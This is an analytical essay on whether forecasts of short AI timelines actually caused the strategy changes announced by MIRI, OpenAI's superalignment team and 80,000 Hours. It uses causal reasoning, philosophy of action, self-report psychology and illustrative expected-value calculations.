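# Short AI timelines as a stated reason for strategy changes at alignment organizations

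## The organizations, their forecasts and the question

Since 2017, several organizations that work on AI risk have changed their strategy, saying they did so wholly or partly because advanced AI looked closer than they had thought. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, took up new research in 2017 partly for this reason. It mentioned a shortage of time again when it dropped that research in 2020 and when it turned to policy in 2023. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set a four-year deadline in 2023 for a problem it considered unsolved. In 2025, the careers charity 80,000 Hours focused most of its new work on AI.

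The problem behind all of these decisions is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. To align current chatbots, developers rely heavily on people to rate a system's answers, then train the system toward the answers those people prefer. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever argued in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that this will not work for systems far smarter than people, because people cannot reliably supervise them. How long researchers have to find a better method depends on when such systems arrive.

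Forecasters usually ask about one of two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. Neither has an agreed test. Fortune (2024) described the AGI that OpenAI wants to build as a single system as smart as any person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a far more exact definition. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. MIRI in 2017 and 80,000 Hours in 2025 announced their changes without defining a threshold.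 Leike and Sutskever wrote about superintelligence and explained in a footnote that they had chosen the word to stress a much higher level of capability than AGI. Dates from different organizations therefore cannot be compared directly.

People in the field call a forecast of this kind a timeline. A timeline is a probability distribution over dates rather than a single date, and the difference matters for anyone making plans. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, the headline figure was AGI by 2050. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Overall, that is roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the experts moved ten percentage points of the overall probability from the 2040s to the years before 2039, the headline would still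 be 2050. But for a research program that needs until 2039 to produce anything useful, the chance that AGI arrives first would rise from 20% to 30%.

"Short timelines" means a substantial probability that AGI or superintelligence arrives within about ten years of the time of speaking. Someone with short timelines can still think a later date is more likely than not.

### Who they are and what they changed

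Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters founded MIRI in 2000 to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They turned it toward alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky stopped believing that greater intelligence brings greater morality. For most of the next two decades, it was best known for mathematical and conceptual research by a small staff. MIRI (2024) says its mission is to address the most serious hazards from smarter-than-human AI.

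OpenAI started its superalignment team in July 2023 under Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment. The team's intermediate goal was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research at roughly human level and that OpenAI could run on a very large scale. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received it.

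80,000 Hours is a careers charity rather than an alignment laboratory, and it steers people into work on AI risk. It publishes guides and a podcast, advises individuals and runs a job board, so a change in its strategy affects which problems and employers its users hear about. It set out its reasons for changing strategy at length in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*.

MIRI made three of the five changes in the table below. Its leaders explained them in *2017 Updates and Strategy*, *2020 Updates and Strategy* and, more briefly, the *April 2024 Newsletter*.

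| Organization | Date of change | Moved from | Moved to | Forecast cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | April 2017 | Mostly published research; broad outreach | More exploratory research, kept private; closer ties with leading AI groups | Moderately higher chance of AGI before 2035 than a year or two earlier |
| MIRI | December 2020 | The research begun in 2017 | No settled plan; a search for more promising approaches | No date; progress too slow given how far off AGI may be |
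| MIRI | 2023, announced January 2024 | Alignment research as top priority | Public communication and policy, aimed at an international halt | Alignment unlikely to be solved in time; AGI possibly only a few years away |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | An alignment team whose methods relied on human supervision | A new team to solve superintelligence alignment within four years | Superintelligence "could arrive this decade" |
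| 80,000 Hours | 2025 | Career research and advice across many problems, with AI ranked first | New effort concentrated on AGI | AGI plausible by 2030; the wording is now "within the next decade" |

Of the forecasts in the last column, only MIRI's from 2017 compares a probability with an earlier one, and it gives no numbers. The 2020 forecast includes no date, and OpenAI's includes a date but no probability.

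### How forecasts moved from 2017 to 2026

For most of this period, forecasters moved their dates earlier. MIRI's modest shift in 2017 came a year after AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat a leading professional at the board game Go. The steepest published shift is that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median for AGI as about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2029 in August 2021. The first two figures are rough because his colleagues inferred them from the odds he had given for 2040, and the third is a forecast of when humanity passes the point of no return. Kokotajlo shortened his estimates sooner and by more than most, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five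 kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. It also found that none of the forecasts looked especially reliable.

Enthusiasm about AI reached a new high in early 2025. OpenAI had released o1 and o3, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Company leaders began to speak of AGI within a few years, and in April Kokotajlo and four coauthors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. Readers often took the title for a prediction of the date, and the coauthors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Enthusiasm then faded, and forecasts moved later. At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, expected AGI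 in July 2031; a year later they expected it in November 2033. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, attributes the change mainly to two disappointments: skill at mathematics and coding had not carried over to messier tasks such as booking a flight, and much of the improvement had come from giving models more time to think, which is expensive to repeat.

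Forecasts then shortened again. By July 2026 Wiblin was calling that earlier episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and programmers found that they could leave it alone with sizable projects. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked about a dozen named forecasters and found that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. One of them, Kokotajlo, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The term refers to the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

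In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, compared eighteen months of AI predictions with what had happened and found nearly all of them too slow, including his own (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). His most striking example is a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those prize problems.

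In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was speeding up the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, meaning one that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, the group member who expected the superhuman researcher soonest had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of such a researcher in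 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

At the end of 2026, the forecasts are very far apart. The experts who gave 2050 answered in the spring, before the autumn's results in mathematics and the METR report, and they used a demanding definition of AGI. But these differences in timing and definition probably do not account for a gap of more than twenty years.

### The question

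Nearly everyone's timelines shortened between 2017 and early 2025, so an organization that changed strategy in those years could truthfully have reported shorter timelines, whatever its reason for the change. An outsider could learn little from that statement about why the organization acted. The question for each row of the table is therefore whether the forecast changed what the organization did or whether the organization used it to explain a choice it had already made.

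Short timelines may not fully explain these strategy changes. MIRI said in 2017 that it had already been drifting in its new directions for various reasons, and 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. Even so, a forecast can speed up a change that was already coming, or lead an organization to make staffing decisions based on a ranking it already had.

Donors need the answer to know which disagreements should affect their giving. A donor who thinks AGI is forty years off has a good reason to stop funding a new strategy if the organization adopted it because of a short forecast. If the organization changed strategy because its old research had failed by its own standards, the donor's forecast matters much less, and the main question is whether the new strategy is any better. MIRI held no formal fundraiser in the winter of 2020, preferring to make its case once its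 plans were firmer.

Some researchers left MIRI when it changed direction in 2020 because it was moving away from the work that suited them. Someone in that position would want to know whether the old program might return if forecast timelines lengthened, as they did in 2025, or whether it had ended regardless of the forecasts.

Forecasters also have an interest in this question, because much of the reason to spend months modeling AI progress is that someone will act differently because of the result. If organizations mostly cite forecasts to support decisions they would have made anyway, a more accurate forecast will change less than forecasters hope. There is also a risk that organizations that have publicly committed to plans that assume an early date will pay the most attention to forecasters who predict one.

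For organizations and individuals tempted to copy the change, 80,000 Hours suggested checking whether their actions match their own best-guess timelines and whether they should aim for results that arrive sooner. It also acknowledged two grounds for disagreeing with its decision: some people expect AGI later or think it less dangerous, while others share its view of AI but still prefer a charity that covers many problems. A group that copies the new strategy because it trusts the forecast has addressed only the first objection.

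## Deciding what kind of influence is being claimed

Most statements organizations make about their timelines don't fit neatly into "cause" or "excuse". In its 2017 announcement, for instance, MIRI gave shorter timelines as one reason for a shift already under way. This is a weaker claim than saying the forecast was the deciding factor, but it isn't an excuse either.

### Five roles a forecast can play

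A hypothetical research group is five years into a program that it expects to take twenty. Its leaders come to think that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. The group drops the program, starts advising governments and tells its donors that the new forecast is the reason. At least five different sequences of events could have led to that announcement.

The forecast may have changed which option the leaders chose. They compared research with advising, and research was better if AGI was decades away but worse if it was ten years away. With their old forecast, they would still be doing research.

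A shorter forecast may have changed only the timing or scale of the move. For example, the leaders may have already agreed to shift gradually into policy advising, hiring a policy specialist each time a researcher left. When their forecast shortened, they may have decided to make the whole switch within a year.

A belief in short timelines may have been one of several sufficient causes of a strategy change, which is called overdetermination. In the same month that the leaders revised their forecast, a colleague found a fatal error in the result the program was based on. Either the new forecast or the error would have been enough to end the program.

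The forecast may instead be an after-the-fact justification for a choice that the leaders made on other grounds. For example, the director may have wanted to work with governments for years and decided in March to do so. In May the director read a forecast of early AGI, found it convincing, and now sincerely remembers it as the reason for the decision.

An organization's leaders may also state a forecast of short timelines mainly to persuade others. For example, a group might move into advising because its researchers keep leaving for better-paid jobs in industry. Its leaders might still open the announcement with the forecast because they expect donors to give more readily to an urgent cause than to a group with a staffing problem.

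A reader can distinguish most of these histories by asking what the group would have done if the forecast had stayed the same, and what it would have done if only the forecast had changed.

| Role of the forecast | If the forecast had stayed the same | If only the forecast had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes which option the group chooses | Research continues | Group moves to advising |
| Changes only timing or scale | Group moves gradually | Research continues |
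| One of several sufficient causes | Group moves to advising | Group moves to advising |
| Supports a choice made on other grounds | Group moves to advising | Research continues |
| Stated mainly to persuade others | Group moves to advising, with a different announcement | Research continues |

A factor is a but-for cause if the group would not have made the decision without it. By that standard, the forecast caused the move only in the first row. In the second row, it caused the speed of the move. The test puts overdetermination in the same class as justification and persuasion, even though an overdetermining forecast was enough to end the program by itself. The right-hand column shows that difference.

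Neither column distinguishes justification from persuasion, because the two differ only in what the leaders believe when they speak. A donor needs to know which it is to decide whether to trust the leaders, but not to judge whether the strategy would change if the forecast were longer.

A forecast often plays more than one role in an announcement. Leaders who acted on a forecast may also put it in the first paragraph because they know donors respond to it. Their motive for publicizing the reason does not make it false.

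### Having a reason and acting on it

The philosopher Donald Davidson addressed a more general version of this problem in a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". People often have several reasons for an action but may act on only one of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that only causation can account for this difference, so the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the action. Many philosophers of the time thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson did more than anyone to overturn that consensus, and the causal view is now dominant.

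By this account, a list of good arguments for a new strategy shows only that the leaders had reasons for it. The hypothetical director who decided in March had a good reason in May, but it came too late to have influenced the decision.

The university notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* describe two parts of a reason in Davidson's sense: a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind, and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. The leaders in the invented example want to do work that produces results before AGI arrives, and they believe that advising governments will do so while their research will not. The forecast contributes to the belief but not to the aim. Two groups with identical forecasts can therefore choose different strategies because their aims differ, even if each is acting on its forecast.

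Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, rejects the conclusion that explaining an action by someone's reasons must be causal explanation. She separates three things that people call a reason: a consideration that really does favor an action, a consideration that the person thought favored it and acted on, and whatever explains the action. In her example, Erin leaves a room because she mistakenly thinks a meeting is over. Nothing favored leaving, but she still left for a reason, and her mistaken belief seems to explain why she went. Similarly, if AGI turns out to be forty years off, the invented group never had a good reason to drop its research, but its leaders may still have dropped it because of the forecast. A forecast's accuracy is therefore very little evidence of whether anyone acted on it.

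### How far to trust sincere reports

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed a large body of psychological research and concluded that asking people which reason they acted on, though the obvious way to find out, often produces sincere but wrong answers.

In one of their own experiments, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked passersby which was the best quality, as if for a consumer survey. The 52 participants chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually all denied it.

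Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain a choice usually do not observe its cause, and instead report what they judge to be a plausible one. Another of their experiments fits this explanation well. Students read an upsetting scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and some of their copies had one or two descriptive passages removed. The passages made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read a description of a baby's messy crib said it had added to the impact. Students whose copies lacked the passages saw them afterwards and predicted almost exactly the effects that the other students had reported.

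An informed outsider asked to guess why an AI risk group changed course in 2023 would very probably have said "short timelines". Leaders who give the same answer may be remembering what happened or making the same guess about themselves, so their statements about timelines are hard to interpret.

People can also get the direction of influence backwards. In another experiment, students who watched a teacher act cold and rigid disliked his accent and mannerisms, while those who saw the same man act warmly mostly liked them. The students who saw the cold version insisted that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. Leaders might similarly find forecasts of short timelines more convincing because they already like a new strategy, then report that the forecasts led them to it.

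Nisbett and Wilson pointed out several of the experiments' limits themselves. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been necessary but not sufficient, in which case a shopper who named something else could have been naming a more important factor. A leader who leaves out one contributing cause may likewise be right about the main one.

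The main reply to Nisbett and Wilson is that people can often report deliberate, recent reasoning accurately. The shoppers never thought about the position of the stockings, so they had nothing to recall, but someone who works through a problem one consideration at a time can remember those considerations, at least for a while. Nisbett and Wilson's own theory allows for much of this, since they expected accurate reports when the real influence is both noticeable and a plausible cause.

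A forecast that colleagues have argued over for months meets both conditions, so self-reports are more likely to be accurate about a change of strategy than about a choice of stockings. The reply also implies that a memo from the weeks of the decision is better evidence than an interview two years later. Even a good memo records only the considerations that people treated as arguments. The philosopher Sandis gives the example of a shopper drawn into a bakery by the smell of bread, even though the smell is not the shopper's reason for buying a loaf. Weariness with a stalled project could similarly draw researchers toward a new one, and nobody would write it down as a reason for the change.

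### What organizations do with information

Organizations have further motives for citing forecasts. Martha Feldman and James March argued in 1981 that organizations collect far more information than their decisions require. They wrote that people in organizations "act first and receive requested information later" (quoted in Eight to Late, *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, 2012). This is partly defensive, because managers know that others will judge their decisions in hindsight and want to have looked into everything. Feldman and March also thought that a thick report signals that the people in charge decide things competently, whether or not they used it.

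A long document on timelines is poor evidence that timelines drove a decision. An organization would want such a document whether it had chosen its strategy carefully or had chosen on instinct and needed to reassure its donors. The document's date is more informative than its length because it can show whether the document was written before the decision.

Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use social research, distinguished seven meanings of "using" research in a 1979 paper, three of which matter most here. In instrumental use, officials apply a finding directly to a pending decision. In conceptual use, research slowly changes how they see a problem. In political use, they cite research to support a side they have already taken. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* lists the conditions that Weiss thought instrumental use requires, including a well-defined decision,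 unambiguous findings that arrive while officials are still deciding, and no strong political interest on the other side. She thought these conditions rarely coincide and that, when they do, the decision is usually minor. She considered conceptual use more common.

Conceptual use fits awkwardly into the five roles because it happens before anyone compares options. Suppose the invented leaders spend three years reading that AGI may be near and gradually stop proposing fifteen-year projects. When they meet to choose a strategy, no long project is on the list, and nobody mentions a forecast, so none appears in the minutes. The forecasts have still determined the outcome, but an observer who looks only for the moment when a forecast tipped a decision will miss this influence.

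The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) endorses the view that government officials use scientific information more often to reinforce an opinion than to form a new one. This may not fully apply to a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, which can change direction without a legislature's consent and where many people read AI forecasts out of professional interest. The Council also doubted that people who use research can themselves sharply distinguish between the ways they use it, and that probably does apply to such a nonprofit.

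### Why an insincere reason can still have effects

A reason stated only for effect may seem to explain nothing. The historian Lewis Namier took that view of politicians' principles. *Moral principles and social change* (Skinner, 2012) describes him as holding that such principles are rationalizations after the fact, play no causal part in what politicians do, and so have no place in explaining it.

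Quentin Skinner answered Namier in a 1974 essay on Viscount Bolingbroke, who led the opposition to the British prime minister Robert Walpole in the 1720s and 1730s. Bolingbroke presented his campaign as a defense of traditional principles that Walpole's own party, the Whigs, professed. Goldie, in *The context of The Foundations*, explains that Skinner was willing to set aside whether Bolingbroke was sincere. Organized opposition looked close to sedition at the time, and Bolingbroke could pursue it only as far as he could justify it to the public as patriotism. His professed principles therefore limited what he could do, whether or not he believed them. Skinner later wrote more generally that someone who wants both to succeed and to appear legitimate faces the problem of "tailoring his projects in order to fit the available normative language". Edling and Mörkenstam (1995), in *Quentin Skinner*,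 stress that such language also makes some actions possible that would otherwise be unacceptable.

Applied to timelines, the argument means that a forecast's role can change. Suppose the invented leaders cite early AGI only to impress donors. A year later, someone proposes a fifteen-year study. The leaders turn it down because donors gave money, and some new employees joined, on the understanding that there is no time for such long projects. The forecast is a but-for cause of this rejection, although it had no effect on the first decision.

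A stated reason constrains a speaker more when it is precise and when someone is checking. Bolingbroke faced a hostile government, whereas an organization that has said only that AGI may come "soon", to donors who already agree, can justify almost anything. If insincere speakers also have to act consistently with their stated reasons, then consistent conduct afterwards is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears.

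### Forecasts, beliefs and the events behind them

In the claim "timelines changed our strategy," "timelines" can mean a published forecast, such as a survey or a scenario. It can also mean the staff's own beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, or the events that changed both the forecasts and those beliefs, usually the release of a surprisingly capable AI system.

Staff who work with new AI systems every day may shorten their own timelines months before a survey shows any change. They may still cite the survey when they explain a strategy change publicly, because readers can check it, even though their own beliefs had already led to the decision. If the survey came out after the decision, it can't have been the cause, but this doesn't show whether the staff's beliefs were. Similarly, when Metaculus forecasts lengthened in 2025, an organization whose staff had not lengthened their own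 timelines had no new reason to reconsider its strategy.

A harder problem is that events can change a group's strategy independently of its forecasts. Suppose a company releases a chatbot that astonishes the public, and the leaders of an alignment group shorten their timelines. In the same month, ministers who had ignored the group for years begin to return its calls. Advising governments is now a better use of the group's time whether AGI is ten years away or thirty. Because the forecast and the strategy change together, the leaders would naturally connect them, but the group might have made the same move with its old forecast.

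The chatbot is then a common cause, an event that produces both the changed forecast and the changed strategy. This is easy to confuse with overdetermination, in which the forecast could have produced the decision by itself, whereas in a pure case of common cause the forecast contributes nothing to the decision. Mixtures are probably more common than either, with the event affecting strategy partly through the forecast and partly through money, public attention or the kind of people who apply for jobs. The most informative comparison would be with someone who saw the same event and received the same calls from ministers but kept a long timeline.

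### Whose reason counts

So far the invented leaders have all agreed with each other. Real founders, employees and funders often disagree about AI timelines, and an organization can act without its members sharing a reason. The organization theorists Daft and Weick point out that organizations can set goals and process information only through the people in them. They still treat an organization's interpretation of events as more than what its individual members think, partly because organizations preserve knowledge and ways of seeing things after the people who brought them have left.

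It helps to ask who had to agree to a particular decision. Suppose the founder of the invented group proposes the move because of the forecast. The researchers expect AGI much later but accept the move because their program has stalled. The board, which allocates the money, has no view about AGI and approves because donors are keen on policy work. If nobody would have proposed the move without the forecast, then the forecast is a but-for cause of the organization's decision, even though only the founder believed it.

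If the board had been planning to order the move anyway, the founder's reason and announcement would be the same, but the forecast would make no difference to the outcome, even if the founder and all twelve researchers believed it. Counting how many people in an organization have short timelines is therefore a poor substitute for knowing who could have stopped the decision or forced it through.

Whoever drafts the announcement has to turn this into a single "we". Because the founder, the researchers and the board must all accept the draft, it will tend to include the reasons that none of them objects to. In the invented case, the draft could play down the forecast because most of the staff doubt it, or emphasize it because short timelines are less embarrassing to cite than a stalled program. An announcement signed by one person is better evidence of that person's reasons than a collective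 announcement is of everybody's, but it still doesn't show what persuaded the people who controlled the money.

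## Calculating whether a shorter timeline would change the plan

The invented research group told its donors that it moved from research to advising governments because AGI looked closer. A reader can ask whether the new forecast could have changed the decision before asking whether the group's leaders meant what they said. If advising was already the better option under the old forecast, or research was still better under the new one, the change in forecast gave leaders who simply compared the two options no reason to switch. An outsider has to guess most of the numbers, but even rough guesses can show which ones the decision depended on.

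### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the group's research program needs 15 more years, then succeeds with probability 0.2, and is worth nothing if AGI arrives first. Its value is 0.2 multiplied by the probability that AGI takes longer than 15 years.

The simplest way to estimate that probability is to assume that arrival times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of AGI arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, is always the same. If the median is m years, the probability that AGI has not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m). With a median of 20 years, that probability is one half after 20 years and one quarter after 40.

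The leaders' old median was 20 years. Their new one is 9, which MIRI (2024) also reported as the median among its researchers in fall 2023. Research is then worth:

- with the 20-year median, 0.2 × 2^(−15/20) = 0.2 × 0.595 = 0.119
- with the 9-year median, 0.2 × 2^(−15/9) = 0.2 × 0.315 = 0.063

The alternative is a campaign to persuade governments to halt AGI development. Suppose its probability of success was 0.05 while ministers ignored the group, and rose to 0.08 after a new chatbot astonished the public. Assume for now that the campaign takes no time and that success is equally valuable either way. The table shows the better option in each case.

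| | Campaign worth 0.05 | Campaign worth 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year median, research worth 0.119 | Research | Research |
| 9-year median, research worth 0.063 | Research | Campaign |

The group would have carried on with research if its forecast had stayed the same or if ministers had remained indifferent. Both changes were therefore necessary for the move, and a leader who credits only one of them gives a true but incomplete explanation.

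Whether a revised forecast crosses the point where the two options tie matters more than the size of the revision. With the campaign at 0.08, they tie at a median of about 11.3 years. A revision from 20 years to 12 would have left research ahead, but a further revision to 11 would have reversed the ranking. With the campaign at 0.05, the median would have to fall below 7.5 years to reverse it.

### Political work takes time too

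A campaign that takes no time is unrealistic. If it instead needs five years, and succeeds with probability 0.10 if it gets them, it is worth 0.084 with the 20-year median and 0.068 with the 9-year median. The shorter forecast still reverses the ranking, but the campaign's lead over research with the 9-year median falls from 0.017 to 0.005.

The two options now tie at a median of exactly ten years, so a group with a median of nine years has little room for error. A revision as large as the one the AI Futures Project reported for Kokotajlo in early 2026, but toward a later date, would make research the better option for the hypothetical group again.

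If the campaign needed ten years, it would be worth only 0.046 with the 9-year median, less than research. The median would have to fall below five years for the campaign to be worth more than research. Short timelines reduce the value of all slow work, including slow political work, so they favor policy over research only if the policy work is faster or loses less from being cut short.

Real political projects vary widely in this respect. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who may later use those offices to reach more influential ones. According to the paper, this support is worth more if AI takes until 2035 or 2045 to automate AI research than if it does so by the end of 2027.

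Hiring more people doesn't always speed up a project. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord compared some kinds of work to building a skyscraper, where each story has to wait for the one below. He called this "serial depth" and said it was the consideration he was least sure about, because examples from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most. A group that says it needs 15 years should be able to explain which steps have to wait for others and which are slow because it has few staff.

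### What a median leaves out

The exponential distribution is convenient but gives too little weight to late arrival. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast's median is four years away, but it gives a 10% chance that such AI takes more than 25 years. An exponential distribution with the same median puts that chance at about 1%.

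This matters most for slow projects. If the invented leaders had a median estimate of nine years but saw a 40% chance that AGI would take more than 15 years, research would be worth 0.08, the same as the original campaign.

The answer also depends on whether unfinished work has any value. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, complained that people abandon promising projects because they might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for faster but worse ones. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) says these people treat work as worthless unless they can finish it by the median date for AGI, ignoring both what a project achieves along the way and the substantial chance that AGI arrives later.

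Ord made a similar mistake about writing another book. He thought AGI was too close for the book to have much effect, because the project would take about five years. But he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so the book kept about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after considering them.

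The invented group's all-or-nothing choice makes the calculation easier to follow, but many real strategy changes are partial. A more realistic calculation would also let a group divide its effort and change the division over time. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* does this by modeling a single funder that chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence.

### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

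Work aimed at an early arrival of AGI may deserve more effort than the probability of early arrival alone suggests. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave two main reasons. First, safety work has diminishing returns, and if AGI arrives soon, few people will have worked on safety by then, so an extra researcher makes more difference. Second, people have a better idea of what will be useful against AI that arrives soon than against AI that arrives in fifty years.

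Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the value of an extra unit of work on safety for AI that arrives within 20 years with the value of the same work on safety for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He reasoned that when people are unsure of a problem's difficulty by several orders of magnitude, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work on it. Increasing the total from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra researcher-year is worth about a hundred times as much in the smaller field.

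On this assumption, the value of work on the early problem relative to the later one is the product of three ratios. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each from colleagues, whose medians were:

- 0.22 for the probability of early arrival relative to later arrival
- 1.5 for how well people can target work on the early problem now, relative to the later one
- 10 for the total work that the later problem will eventually receive, relative to the early one

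The product is 3.3, so work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as work on the later one. This was true even though these researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as later arrival.

That calculation assumes today's work has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which a 1% increase in work today leads to 1% more total work at every later date. The later problem then benefits from decades of growth, and the calculation multiplies only two ratios, the 0.22 for probability and a ratio of past work on the two problems, which his colleagues estimated at 3. The result is 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He thought the truth probably lay between the two models and tentatively concluded that the field should put more work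 into early scenarios.

The formula's inputs are much less certain than they look. Five people independently estimated the ratio of total work, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion, and that the conclusion also depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

His argument can change which causes were necessary in the worked example. Suppose that if AGI takes more than 15 years, other researchers have a good chance of solving the problem first, so the group's research makes only half as much difference. Research is then worth 0.059 with the old forecast and 0.031 with the new one. It beats the campaign, originally worth 0.05, only if neither the forecast nor the politics has changed. Either change alone is now enough to make the group switch, so when both happen, neither is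 a but-for cause. An outsider who knows the group's forecasts exactly but guesses wrong about what other researchers will achieve could therefore misjudge which causes were necessary.

The main objection to giving early scenarios extra weight is that there may be too little time to do anything useful about them. Forethought points out that if AI automates AI research by the end of 2027, funders will probably not manage to spend most of their money well, because starting projects and training researchers takes time. With eight more years, both money and understanding can grow. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large by 2035.

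According to the note, people trying to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most influence if automation is two to ten years away. Researchers who can start immediately should focus on the shorter end of that range and funders on the longer end. The note describes its estimates as rough. If this advice is right, a laboratory and a foundation with identical forecasts should plan for different years.

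### Planning for a date is different from predicting it

A planning date is the date by which an organization tries to have its work ready. It depends on the forecast and on how much the organization could achieve in each scenario. Cotton-Barratt thought it could be right to work on an early-arrival scenario with a probability of only 1%, although in most cases the work would look like a waste afterwards. OpenAI's four-year deadline was a planning date. Leike explained in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that it was chosen to be realistic while keeping the problem urgent.

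In the newsletter Multiplier, Trevor Levin works through an example of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036. If AGI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because five years at 1.4 times their normal effectiveness produce as much as seven years at their normal effectiveness. If the person uses a probability distribution over AGI arrival dates instead of a single date, the degree is slightly better.

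Levin then asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may come before or after AGI. He uses rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who placed 15% of these decisions' importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and the rest later. Taking the degree loses the student the first 15 points but gains 40% of the next 45, or 18 points, so it is worthwhile.

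Finally, Levin adjusts for how much difference one person can make. He triples the weight on decisions before 2029, when fewer people will be working on the problem, and cuts the weight on those after 2036 to a third. After he rescales the total to 100%, 44% falls before 2029 and 43% between 2029 and 2036. The degree now loses the student 44 points and gains 17, so the student should start work immediately. Levin says his multipliers may be totally wrong.

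Between the last two steps, the weight on the years before 2029 rose from 15% to 44% and the decision reversed, but no forecast changed. Similarly, an organization could start planning for AGI by 2030 without having shortened its timeline, perhaps because it noticed that few others were preparing for that case.

Ord recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into early scenarios than their probability would justify. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may be going further and betting on an early arrival, at the expense of projects that need five years or more. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one commenter replied that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes later, whereas work aimed at long timelines is less likely to remain useful if AGI arrives early. Someone who agrees can plan for an early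 date without being confident in that date.

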